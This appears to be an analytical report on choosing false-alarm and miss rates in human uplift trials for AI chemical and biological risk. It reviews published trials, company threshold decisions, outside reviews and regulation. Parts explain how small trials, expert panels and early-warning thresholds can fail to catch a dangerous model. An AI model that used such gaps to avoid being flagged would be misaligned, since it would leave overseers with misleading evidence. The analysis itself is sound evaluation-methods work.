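Researchers have proposed two sets of error rates for uplift studies. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and lower the miss rate from the conventional 20 percent to 5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent and gives no target for the miss rate. Either change requires about 1.7 times as many participants as the conventional design. A lower false-alarm rate makes a positive result more trustworthy. A developer that wants to clear a model needs the lower miss rate, because it makes a null result more trustworthy.

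Running a study requires a judgement about which error is worse. A public body should make that judgement, because it answers both to the people a missed danger would harm and to the users a false alarm would harm.

### Equal error rates and a fivefold effect

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have at least 95 percent power with α at 0.05. Many Registered Reports, which are studies a journal accepts before researchers collect data, already meet that standard.

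This proposal makes the two error rates equal, although Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as inverting the usual priorities. Swapping Cohen's conventional rates would give a false-alarm rate of 20 percent and a miss rate of 5 percent. Equal rates are best when K is about 1, meaning that the two errors are equally harmful after weighting each by its probability. If K is 1/10, the best rates for the invented trial with 146 people per arm are about 17 percent for false alarms and 1 percent for misses.

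The effect size a study is designed to detect matters even more than its error rates. If 6.6 percent of people succeed unaided, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a one-sided test needs only about 44 people per arm to have 95 percent power for the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example. A study of that size could follow the recommendation in full, yet it would miss a tripling 41 percent of the time and a doubling 73 percent. Detecting a doubling with 95 percent power takes about 438 people per arm.

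Past results also suggest that a fivefold threshold is too high. In the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, the largest reported ratio of aided to unaided performance is 2.5, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Most of these ratios compare average scores, so they don't translate directly into success rates. But a fivefold ratio is impossible on any test where unaided people score more than a fifth of the maximum.

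Raising power as proposed would still be a large improvement on current practice. One of the listed studies had eight people in each group and another had ten. By the bell-curve formula, comparing two groups of eight gives 95 percent power only for effects of about 1.6 standard deviations or larger, which is twice the size Cohen called large.

### A stricter threshold for new claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (corresponding author Rokas Gipiškis) reserves its 0.005 threshold for new claims about what AI causes. It recommends describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not. It argues for strictness on the grounds that early studies set precedents for a young field, that researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and that the results affect deployment decisions.

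An early miss can set a bad precedent too, as when Peppin and colleagues drew reassurance from the small RAND and OpenAI studies.

Where no earlier results exist, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. They set no target for power. With the usual 80 percent power and a two-sided test at 0.005, a study would need 167 people per group to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and 296 to detect an effect of 0.3. A study with 55 people per group would miss an effect of 0.4 about 76 percent of the time at 0.005, compared with 45 percent at the usual 0.05.

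The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. The exception for large studies is hard to justify on grounds of power. With 1,000 people per group and α at 0.005, a study would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which Cohen called small, only about 5 percent of the time. The case for an exception is much stronger for small studies of dangerous tasks.

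### Where the 0.005 threshold comes from

The guidelines take their threshold from a proposal for science in general. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) recommended 0.005 as the default threshold for claims of new discoveries and proposed calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They argued that a two-sided p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence because, under reasonable assumptions, it multiplies the odds that an effect is real by only 2.5 to 3.4. A p-value of 0.005 multiplies those odds by 14 to 26.

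Their second argument was that false positives make up a large share of significant findings when most tested ideas are wrong. If there is one real effect for every ten that do not exist, at least a third of significant findings will be false at the 0.05 threshold, even with perfect power, compared with 5 percent at 0.005. In a large project that repeated psychology experiments, half of the original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24 percent of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

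The second argument is weaker if uplift is common. If half of the tested models give real uplift, only about 6 percent of positive results from conventional studies with 80 percent power are false alarms, close to what Benjamin and colleagues hoped for from the stricter threshold. Null results are then the bigger problem. In the invented trial with 75 people per arm, about 20 percent of null results would come from models with real uplift at α = 0.05, and about 37 percent at α = 0.005.

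Benjamin and colleagues recommend larger samples and follow-up studies to address the concern about missed effects, but a follow-up comes too late if the developer has already released the model.

They also limited their proposal to standards of evidence, "not standards for policy action", and agreed that the right threshold depends partly on the relative harm of the two errors. So a developer that cited their article to justify ignoring a p-value of 0.03 in a weapons study would be misusing it.

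Daniel Lakens and dozens of colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018), which shares its title with the later primer by Maier and Lakens. They rejected any universal threshold and proposed that researchers choose and defend their own α before collecting data, ideally by weighing costs and benefits. The best α could be above or below 0.05. They pointed out that the difference in replication rates had a p-value of 0.015, so it was only suggestive by the standard they were disputing. Some of the difference might come from researchers who tried several analyses until one gave a p-value just below 0.05.

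Their practical objections apply strongly to uplift studies. Larger samples leave less money for replications and lead researchers to rely on people who are easy to recruit, such as undergraduates. They mention animal research, where scientists must weigh the number of animals used against the consequences of a false alarm. Uplift researchers face a similar trade-off, because every additional participant practises skills that could be misused.

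*Redefine or Justify?*, a later comment on the dispute, sided with the 0.005 threshold. One advantage of a fixed threshold in misuse testing is that a developer cannot adjust it to suit itself. Lakens and colleagues would have reviewers judge the choice of threshold before data collection, which helps if the reviewers are independent and can reject it.

### How many more people each proposal needs

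The table compares the proposals with the conventional design. The third column applies to two-sided tests in general. The last two columns give the number of people per arm that the invented trial would need to detect a rise in the success rate from 12 to 27 percent.

| False-alarm rate (α) | Power | Participants relative to the conventional design | People per arm, two-sided test | People per arm, one-sided test |
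|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 1 | 106 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.7 | 175 | 146 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 1.7 | 180 | 158 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 2.5 | 267 | 240 |
| 0.20 | 95% | 1.1 | 116 | 84 |

The two proposals require nearly the same number of participants, so a developer cannot reject either one as much more expensive. Meeting both takes two and a half times the conventional number. If each participant is paid about $3,700, as assumed earlier for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, meeting both would add about $1.2 million to the cost of the invented trial.

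The last row swaps Cohen's two rates. With a one-sided test, this design needs exactly as many people as the conventional one, because the formula adds the same two numbers in either order. Researchers can therefore reverse the usual priorities without recruiting anyone extra, but they will wrongly flag one harmless model in five.

### Trusting a positive result and trusting a null result

In a 2016 blog post, Lakens argued that false alarms matter more than misses because raising the false alarm rate (α) weakens the evidence from a significant result faster than raising the miss rate does. With α at 0.05 and 80 percent power, a significant result is 16 times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not (0.80 divided by 0.05). Doubling α to 0.10 halves that ratio to 8, whereas the miss rate would have to triple, from 20 to 60 percent, to halve it.

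The arithmetic is correct but applies only to significant results. For a null result, the equivalent ratio is (1 − α)/β, which depends mainly on the miss rate, β.

| False-alarm rate (α) | Power | Strength of a positive result as evidence for uplift | Strength of a null result as evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 16 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 160 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
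| 0.005 | 95% | 190 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 95% | 4.8 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Lowering α to 0.005 multiplies the strength of the evidence from a positive result by ten, and raising power to 95 percent multiplies the strength of the evidence from a null result by four. Each change has almost no effect on the other kind of result. A scientist announcing that AI makes novices better at laboratory work should therefore care most about the lower α, while a developer citing a null result as grounds for release needs the higher power. When a reader asked whether the consequences of the two errors should matter, Lakens agreed that they could, but said that his post was about evidence.

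Much of the disagreement therefore arises because people are asking different questions. For example, researchers can publish a result with a p-value of 0.03 as suggestive while the developer keeps its safeguards on.

The guidelines offer their framework both to journals and to governance bodies that review the evidence behind companies' compliance with AI rules. A regulator that applied the 0.005 threshold in such a review would be using a standard for discoveries to decide whether to act on a warning. The guidelines could avoid this by limiting the threshold to published claims and setting a minimum statistical power for any study that a developer uses as reassurance.

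### Reporting estimates or mechanisms instead

Some researchers would drop the threshold. *Justify Your Alpha* recommends abandoning the label "statistically significant", and many of the researchers who proposed 0.005 also say they prefer other methods. Readers with different concerns can all use an estimate and its interval, but researchers still have to decide how precise the estimate must be.

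*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* goes further, arguing that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It recommends that researchers instead record what participants do at each step, including the number and kind of their mistakes.

In a pilot for that study, a ChatGPT model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Observations like this might give a developer ideas for safeguards that a p-value would not, such as having a model refuse to give instructions for operating specific laboratory equipment.

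The paper also offers a rule of thumb for sample size in place of a power calculation. The number of people in the group using AI should be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If a dedicated attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that happen about 1 percent of the time.

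The rule is based on the sensible idea that rare successes matter. An attacker who succeeds in 1 percent of attempts and gives up after 1 percent of failures has about an even chance of eventually succeeding. But replacing the test with observation still leaves a miss rate, though the paper does not use that term. If each person has a 1 percent chance of success, a group of 100 will contain no successes about 37 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent takes about 300 people.

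The paper justifies its approach partly on the grounds that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. However, a developer needs such an answer when deciding whether to release a model without safeguards.

### What people who run uplift studies worry about

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which six were mainly about biology and seven examined the worst an attacker might do with AI. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

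Paskov and colleagues left statistical validity out of their classification because their interviewees reported hardly any statistical problems. The difficulties concerned what to measure, what caused the results and how far the results generalised. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on the others. Another expected complete beginners to show little uplift until they had spent perhaps six months learning to use AI. A third found that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still preparing its experiment.

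These problems can easily matter more than α and β. Suppose a model helps with only one of four routes to a weapon, and researchers pick one route at random to test. Even with 95 percent power on that route, they have only about a 24 percent chance of detecting the uplift. Raising α or adding participants on the same route would hardly help.

But the interviews do not show that the studies have enough power. A study with the median sample, split equally between two arms, would miss the uplift in the invented trial about 35 percent of the time with a one-sided test at 0.05, and 71 percent of the time at 0.005. Researchers notice when participants cheat or a model changes, but they don't notice a miss because it looks the same as a correct null result.

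Paskov and colleagues warn that weak or poorly reported studies can create false confidence or lead to needlessly burdensome rules. They recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs, which could also reduce misses. If two independent trials each have a 24 percent chance of missing uplift, both will miss it only about 6 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5 to about 10 percent. The benefit shrinks if both trials use the same task or the same kind of beginner, because they may miss the uplift for the same reason.

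### Can an evaluator leave the choice to someone else?

Most of the statistical literature leaves the choice of error rates to the investigator, as Neyman and Pearson did. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether investigators can avoid this choice.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgments when they accept hypotheses. No amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on the ethical importance of a mistake. In a passage that Wavell quotes, Rudner says we need much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because how sure we must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be."

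By Rudner's argument, an evaluator who tells a developer or a government that a model "gives no uplift" has already judged how bad missing real uplift would be. Even an evaluator who uses the conventional error rates makes this judgement, by adopting the one Cohen made for psychologists who had no better basis for choosing. Rudner's argument does not settle whose values the evaluator should use, and a developer and a government may have very different ones.

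Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave decisions to the people who have to act. One of his reasons was that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes. Someone giving a vaccine to children needs more assurance that it contains no live virus than someone giving it to animals, so the scientist who tests the batch cannot set one standard of acceptance that suits both.

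In the laboratory trial, for example, the pooled analysis gave about a 13 percent chance that AI more than doubled novices' success on a typical task. If a doubling is the effect that matters, safeguards are worthwhile for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm (0.87 divided by 0.13). A developer who puts the ratio at 5 would leave them off, and a government that puts it at 50 would require them. Both could use the same report, and its writers would not have to choose the ratio.

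Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey's approach also gives little help before a study begins, when an evaluator has to choose a sample size. Choosing well requires knowing how much uncertainty the decision-maker will tolerate.

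### Judgements hidden in the data

Heather Douglas made a different objection in 2000, arguing that value judgements enter well before anyone accepts a hypothesis or reports its probability, because scientists make uncertain choices about methods and about how to classify what they observe. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists examined liver slides from the same rats and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes false alarms more likely and misses less likely. The final probability depends on those choices, even if the statistician who calculates it has no view about dioxin.

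*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports the Los Alamos pilot, in which three times as many people completed the experiment on the first attempt with ChatGPT as without it. But a laboratory test found none of the intended protein in the sample from one of the people who had completed it with ChatGPT. If success means producing the protein, which was the purpose of the task, the ratio falls to two. In a larger study, the choice of how to define success could change the conclusion.

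The treatment of dropouts in the laboratory trial and OpenAI's threshold of 8 out of 10 were similar decisions. An evaluator following Jeffrey's advice would make such decisions before calculating any probability, and a reader who saw only the probability would not know about them.

Researchers can limit the problem by setting the rules for borderline cases before they collect data, and by hiding who used AI from the people who apply those rules. These steps stop anyone from favouring one group, but someone could still choose a rule that makes the groups look alike, so the evaluator should also report whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable rules.

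### Reporting to a developer or to a government

Jeffrey's division of labour works best when the decision-maker is accountable for both kinds of error. A developer suffers most of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and delays, but only part of the harm from a miss. If the evaluator reports a probability and the developer alone decides how low it must be, the developer may give very little weight to the public's losses. An evaluator working for a developer therefore needs a limit on misses set by someone else. The developer should be free to be more cautious than the limit requires.

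The evaluator also needs permission to publish. Paskov and colleagues report that one interviewee recommended securing publication rights by contract, and add that an evaluator's ability to negotiate may depend on its relationship with the developer. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. When details of a dangerous task must stay secret, the evaluator can still publish the sample size, the estimate and the effects the study was likely to miss.

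A government is better placed to choose the error rates because it answers to users, companies and potential victims. But a ministry that wants its country to lead in AI may prefer not to hear about uplift, and a security agency may be too ready to restrict a model. Publishing the chosen error rates before the trial lets others challenge them and makes it harder for officials to change them if they dislike the result.

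Officials can make this choice without understanding α and β. They can say how large an increase in success would worry them and how often they would accept missing it, and a statistician can turn their answers into a sample size. For example, if they would accept missing a doubling from 6.6 percent in at most one study in 20, and α is 0.05, the study needs the 438 people per arm calculated above. If nobody will pay for a study that large, the officials will have to say whether they would accept more false alarms or more misses.

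One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking study designers, decision-makers and affected communities, before anyone knows the results, how well a task represents the real danger, and recording what they think different results would imply. That would give the people who use a study a say in choosing its error rates.

Often no public body has set a limit. The evaluator can then list the miss rate for several effect sizes, such as a doubling, a tripling and a fivefold increase, even if a minister or an executive insists on a yes-or-no answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes clarity about statistical power as especially important when limited resources have kept the sample small.

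## What do AI developers and regulators do when a study cannot rule uplift out?

When Anthropic cannot rule uplift out, it treats the model as dangerous and restricts it. It first did this in May 2025, after a trial with eight to ten people per group. It now presumes that its leading models could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, so it no longer has to choose error rates for that question. It still has to choose them for a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. To assess whether a model crosses it, Anthropic relies on small panels of experts, and outsiders do not know what score would count as crossing.

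### The presumption in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to capability thresholds. A model reaches the lower chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons.

Developers publish their tests of a model in a system card. Anthropic wrote in the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. But Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as passing, so Anthropic treated it as passing too. Anthropic took the same approach in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and also released the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as if it had CB-1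 capabilities.

The presumption therefore carries over to each new model, and Anthropic does not need a trial to keep it in place. The company may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already running. It may also skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping trials saves money and means that fewer participants practise dangerous skills. But anyone who later wanted to argue for lifting the safeguards would need the measurements those trials would have provided.

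The presumption has a downside for users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, and at launch they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic made the biology filter narrower and more precise in August but kept the presumption.

A developer can treat a model as dangerous and still fail to apply its safeguards. Anthropic had correctly declined to assume that its models were safe, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

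### The 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4

The presumption began with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's system card for that model and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test can show that a model falls below a threshold, because the model fails at something that a dangerous model could do. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is harder to run and usually involves human participants. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests for these two models.

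Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent, and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic reported these results as 1.70-fold uplift for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

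Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable, while uplift of fivefold or more, or a raw gain of 0.8, would create significant additional risk. No model could have reached either of the higher thresholds in this trial. The internet group averaged 25 percent, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only fourfold and the raw gain 0.75.

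Opus 4's result was below the 2.8-fold limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule the danger out. Outside experts who had questioned the model at length also found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic released Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, and called this "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It released Sonnet 4 with its ordinary safeguards.

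### How much the trial could rule out

Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate, miss rate or power for the trial. It reported a margin of 13 points for the internet and Opus 4 groups' averages and 11 points for the Sonnet 4 group's average, but did not say what the margins represent. The table shows approximate 95 percent intervals for the uplift ratios under three possible meanings of the margins, assuming nine people per group.

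| If the margins are | Opus 4 (reported as 2.53) | Sonnet 4 (reported as 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| standard deviations of individual scores | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| 95 percent margins on the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| standard errors of the average | 0.8 to 8.3 | 0.5 to 5.8 |

However the margins are interpreted, the trial could not exclude uplift above 2.8-fold for Opus 4, so Anthropic was right not to rely on the average. For Sonnet 4, the interval excludes 2.8 only if the margins are standard deviations. Anthropic had other reasons to clear Sonnet 4, including expert testing that found it similar to an older model. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, which made it more likely that the trial would miss dangerous uplift.

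The decisions also give a rough idea of how Anthropic weighed the two errors. If the margins are standard deviations and nothing else was known beforehand, there was about a 30 percent chance that Opus 4's true uplift exceeded 2.8-fold. Stricter safeguards were then the better choice if a miss was more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.70 divided by 0.30). For Sonnet 4 the chance was about 1 percent, so leaving the stricter safeguards off made sense unless a miss was about 100 times as bad. Anthropic could have made both decisions by treating a miss as anywhere between 2.3 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so its precaution with Opus 4 did not require an extreme fear of misses.

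Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applies the stricter standard both to models that have crossed the threshold and to those for which crossing "has not been ruled out". The company did not set a numerical target because, the report argues, the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Instead, the company aims to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. The difficulty of quantifying the risk is a fair reason not to publish an expected death toll, but it doesn't explain the missing power calculation, because the chance that a trial detects a 2.8-fold uplift does not depend on how many attacks there would be.

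The safeguards also involve a judgement about missed dangers. Anthropic designed them mainly against attackers who need help over weeks or months. Its main analysis provisionally excluded people who might get what they need from a short exchange, though Anthropic acknowledged that it could not say with confidence how likely that was.

### A null result that Anthropic did not use

Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight participants, some of whom had Claude while the others had only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the pilot found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well at the tasks, which were fairly basic.

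A study this small could hardly have detected uplift. If four people had Claude and four did not, a one-sided exact test on a pass-or-fail task would be significant only if all four with Claude succeeded and all four without it failed. That could not happen because the internet group did well. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way and helped pay for a larger study.

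That study was apparently the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant uplift. Anthropic kept presuming that its newer models were dangerous after the result came out in February 2026. This was reasonable, since the trial had tested older models and could not rule out a doubling of success. The case also shows how hard it is to end a presumption of danger with a null result while models keep improving, even when the developer helped pay for the study.

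### The threshold for new weapons

A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to developing new weapons. It must enable a well-resourced team to complete a project that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

The wording used to be broader. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, ConductAtlas' automated summary of the policy change, the earlier version focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic called the change a clarification. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version covers only substitution for scarce expertise and excludes other ways a model could help.

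The new wording probably raises the smallest effect of concern in an uplift study. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore give dangerous help to capable people and still fall below the threshold. Anthropic could settle whether the change was more than a clarification by publishing its judgement of Mythos 5 under the old wording.

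### Small panels and missing scores

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on experts who developed dangerous scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant that the model provided rare, crucial insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given a model that score. The median score among the biologists was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

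How reassuring that is depends on how many experts must give a model a 4 for it to cross the threshold, which cannot be determined from the scores alone. Suppose a model performed at the top level, and each of three experts had an independent 70 percent chance of recognising it. If one score of 4 were enough, the panel would miss the model about 3 percent of the time. If two experts had to agree, it would miss the model 22 percent of the time, and if all three had to agree, 66 percent. The experts actually gave the same model scores of 0 and 3, which suggests that they would not agree easily.

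Another exercise tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists with the model had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

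With only five teams, no result could have been statistically significant. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three of the others, that would happen by luck one time in ten. A lack of difference is the worrying result in this exercise, because it suggests that the model can replace specialists. A small sample can easily hide a real difference, so it makes a false alarm more likely than a miss. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much the model helped. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task was impossible without the model, but no team attempted it that way.

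*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model probably did not reach CB-2 but criticised Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts. It also questioned an automated test in which the model designed genetic sequences. The reviewers estimated that the human competitors had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. This difference could make the model look weaker than it is, and recruiting more experts would not correct that kind of error.

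The reviewers mainly objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had let outsiders test a version of the model for other dangers. They suggested giving an assessor all the non-public data and letting the assessor publish conclusions. The assessor could then tell the public how likely the original tests were to miss a danger, although this would not reduce that likelihood.

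### Mythos 5.2 and the sudden jump

Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes several of the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released in September. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

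Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thinks Anthropic's judgements of this kind are mostly good. But he asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", meaning the day someone finds a way round the models' remaining weaknesses.

The doubt is reasonable because Anthropic's argument rests on particular weaknesses, such as poor judgement and a lack of original ideas. If a new model or a new way of using one removed these weaknesses all at once, the results for earlier models would give little warning. The estimate of working days nearly doubled between two models released about seven weeks apart, but the decision stayed the same. The decision may have been correct, but without a numerical threshold fixed in advance, nobody can say how close the model came to it or how often the tests would miss a model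 that had crossed it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also made precautionary classifications, rating models "High" for biological risk since 2025. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an unofficial research summary, OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it expected its next generation of models to reach the high-risk classification under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. It based this forecast on a trend, before it had test results for those models. Anticipating the risk in this way makes a missed danger less likely during the weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, when there is no time for a large trial.

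Google DeepMind uses early-warning thresholds, which are meant to trigger an alert before a model becomes dangerous. The alert has to come early enough to allow for both progress between tests and errors in the tests. Suppose a score of 80 would be dangerous, scores could rise by 20 points before the next test, and the standard error is 5 points. An alert at 60 would allow for the progress, but it would miss half of the models whose true score is exactly 60. To miss only 5 percent of them, the company would have to set the alert at about 52.

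Neither approach measures how much a model helps people compared with the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Google asked experts whether an early Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. Nobody attempted the questions without the model, so the test measured the accuracy of its answers, not how much it helped people. Vaccaro and colleagues add that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their commitments with different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, so their results are hard to compare.

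In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic, the Opus 4 study, and none for the six other companies it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4.

### Laws and government testers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now affect these decisions, and both cover Anthropic's models. Anthropic describes how it complies, including by using external evaluators, in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

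That framework defines CB-1 and CB-2 the same way as Anthropic's policy, including the new wording about substituting for experts. Anthropic therefore writes the thresholds it cites to show that it complies. This would be avoided if a public body chose the smallest effect of concern.

Governments also do some of the testing. At the time of Opus 4, Anthropic ran no tests of its own for nuclear and radiological risks, but the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, had been evaluating the company's models since February 2024. For chemical risks, Anthropic drew on analysis by the UK and US AI institutes.

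The nuclear agency shares only high-level measures with Anthropic, to protect sensitive information, and Anthropic does not publish the results, so the public cannot tell whether the agency's tests are likely to miss a dangerous model. The agency could publish how large an improvement its tests can detect, and how reliably, without revealing the questions.

### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts, is an attempt to make such disclosures routine. It mainly covers automated tests, but its preliminary guidance on human studies includes the advice on statistical power described earlier. It gives Anthropic's trial of the Claude 4 models as an example of a valuable test that is less useful if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

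Many of the standard's requirements suit human trials as well. The table applies some of them to Anthropic's account of that trial.

| What the standard asks for | What Anthropic published about the trial |
|---|---|
| Results that would rule the danger in or out | Acceptable at 2.8-fold or less, significant risk at fivefold or more |
| Who the human participants were | Eight to ten per group, hired through two outside firms, with no description of their backgrounds |
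| Who graded the work, and how far graders agreed | Deloitte, using a detailed rubric, with no measure of agreement |
| Uncertainty in the results | A margin for each average, without a definition |
| What would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance | Nothing beyond the two uplift limits |

Anthropic did well on the first requirement, which many developers would find the most uncomfortable. It could supply the missing details in perhaps a paragraph, and none of them would help an attacker. If a detail would help an attacker, the standard recommends that the developer show it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

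Under the standard, a report should also state how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. Both are relevant to whether a danger was missed, because a team with two days to read an ambiguous result is more likely to overlook a problem, and readers would learn from a published dissent that the decision was close.

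But the standard assesses only how well a developer reports a test. A company could get full marks by disclosing everything about an eight-person trial, even though the trial would miss most real effects.

### Does presuming danger replace the choice of error rates?

For known weapons, leading AI models are largely presumed dangerous. Presuming that every leading model is dangerous gives a false-alarm rate of 100 percent and a miss rate of zero, as does always intervening to save the koalas. If misses are bad enough, a developer loses very little by presuming danger instead of running a small trial. But the presumption is a poor substitute for a large study if someone is willing to fund one.

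Someone still has to decide when to start presuming that models provide uplift. In May 2025 Anthropic applied that presumption to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4, partly on the basis of a trial with about nine people per group. Any other developer whose models are approaching that level faces the same decision, and a weak study could lead it to apply the presumption too late.

Choosing error rates is harder at CB-2. The possible harm is greater and world-leading experts are scarce, so a large randomised trial is much less practical than it is with novices. Anthropic has reduced the danger of a miss by taking precautions early. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 but still restricted access to the model's more advanced biological abilities, as it had with Mythos 5, so at least some safeguards were already in place if that judgement was wrong.

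*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a proposal from June 2026, points out that developers now make many decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. It recommends formal warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model reduces the obstacles to making a weapon. Each level would need its own evidence and error rates. A false alarm at a low level might lead only to more testing, so a developer could let weaker evidence trigger that level.

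Frequent releases also give testers more chances to notice that models have crossed CB-2. But Anthropic's assessments use similar tasks and scales and probably many of the same experts, so a weakness in the method could make testers miss the same danger in several models in a row.

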